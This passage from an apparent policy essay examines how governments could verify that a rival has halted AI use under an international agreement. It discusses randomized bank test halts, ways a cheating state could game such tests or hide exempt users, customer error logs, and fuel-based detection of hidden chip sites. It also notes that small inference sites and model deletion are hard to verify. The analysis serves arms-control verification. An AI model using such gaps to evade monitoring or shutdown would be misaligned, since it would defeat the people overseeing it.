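With a published list of exemptions, the receiver would know which services should fail and which should keep working. If an AI assistant answered the phone at a bank that was not on the list, the receiver would have direct evidence of a violation. The June restrictions came close to providing such a list, since an annex to the Commerce Department's letter named the organisations that could use Mythos 5. However, Axios reports that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, reserved the right to change the list "at any time". A cheating government could use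 that freedom to add a military contractor under a harmless name, or to exempt any company the receiver caught. The rivals would need to agree on a notice period for changes and a limit on each exempt user's computing power. Publishing the full list might also help attackers choose targets, so the sender might prefer to show it only to the receiver.

Short, announced test halts would measure dependence directly, which surveys of AI use cannot do. For example, 50 of a country's 100 largest banks, chosen at random, could switch off their AI phone assistants for one day while the other 50 kept theirs on. If the share of calls answered normally has a standard deviation of about 20 percentage points across banks, the difference between the two groups would have a standard error of 4 points, so one day would be enough to detect a fall of 12 points or more. Both sides would then have a measurement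 of what a real halt does to banks, at least on its first day.

The sender could game a test in either direction. A government planning a complete sham would want to look independent of AI, so it might bring in extra staff for the day and later explain that its economy hardly needed the assistants. A government planning to stage losses might do the reverse. Announcing the test only a day or two ahead would limit both tricks. Even an honest test can mislead, because customers can put off a call for a day but not for three months. Banks also learn from each test how to manage without AI, so the measurement slowly goes out of date. Still, a country that practises shutting down is better prepared for an emergency. The procedures that *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* recommends need testing anyway, and Scher and colleagues propose introducing their agreement in stages, which could leave room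 for trials.

Access to foreign customers' data would give the receiver many more records like the Dutch company's repair log, and some of them may already exist. Thoughtworks advises companies to track how much text their AI models process and where errors suddenly increase, so a customer abroad that follows this advice could date a shutdown to the minute. The receiver could ask its own companies to share these logs, although some would refuse because they fear exposing their business.

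A sender could defeat this check by cutting off foreign users while still serving its own. The June order applied only to foreign nationals. If Anthropic had found a way to cut them off and keep serving Americans, European customers' logs would have shown a complete shutdown while American offices kept using the models. Foreign customers' data are therefore much better evidence about the service they buy than about AI use inside the country that sells it.

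### Alarms and inspections

Physical checks have an advantage over all of these measures because they examine the machines. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, published on the If Anyone Builds It website, which argues for stopping work on superintelligence, estimates that each advanced chip uses about as much power as an average American home. A hidden site with 10,000 chips and its own diesel generators would need about one tank truck of fuel a day, and a site with 200,000 chips would need 20. Someone could notice the trucks whether or not the country's banks depended on AI.

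Small sites are much harder to find. At the same rate, a hundred chips would need one truck every hundred days, which would attract no attention. That is too few chips to train a frontier model, but plenty to run one. Scher and Thiergart consider inference hard to monitor because the verifier has to know about every running copy of a model. Verifying that a model has been deleted is also an unsolved problem, according to Barnett, who puts the size of the best openly available models at about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

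The most thorough option Barnett describes is for states to power off or disconnect their AI chips and let inspectors from rival countries confirm it. This would end the economic benefits of running AI, so it would probably cause a lot of disruption. But the inspectors would not need to measure the disruption, because they could see that the chips had no power. Barnett treats this option as a last resort, for when states do not trust any method of monitoring chips in use. The inspectors could still vouch only for the chips they had found.

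Governments want technical evidence even from their own companies. Under the kill switch bill, a company would have to confirm that it had carried out a shutdown order, and the homeland security department would have to verify this by audit, telemetry, on-site inspection or some other forensic review. The department could also demand testimony and documents. A foreign rival has none of these powers unless the state claiming to have halted grants them, but that doesn't make economic disruption, such as queues at a bank, any stronger as evidence.

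Economic evidence is most useful for deciding when to ask for an inspection, because it is easy to collect and needs no permission. Suppose a highly dependent country announces a halt, and on the third day nearly all of the 20 organisations drawn from the agreed list are working normally. The receiver should ask for an explanation rather than restart its own AI on that evidence alone. The sender could answer by showing its reserve staff's payroll or by letting inspectors into its data centres. A refusal would also be informative, and Baker and colleagues suggest that verifiers could presume a violation when a state won't cooperate, as they can in nuclear non-proliferation. If the 20 organisations are seriously disrupted, the receiver has less reason to inspect the banks, but almost as much reason as before to inspect the military data centres.
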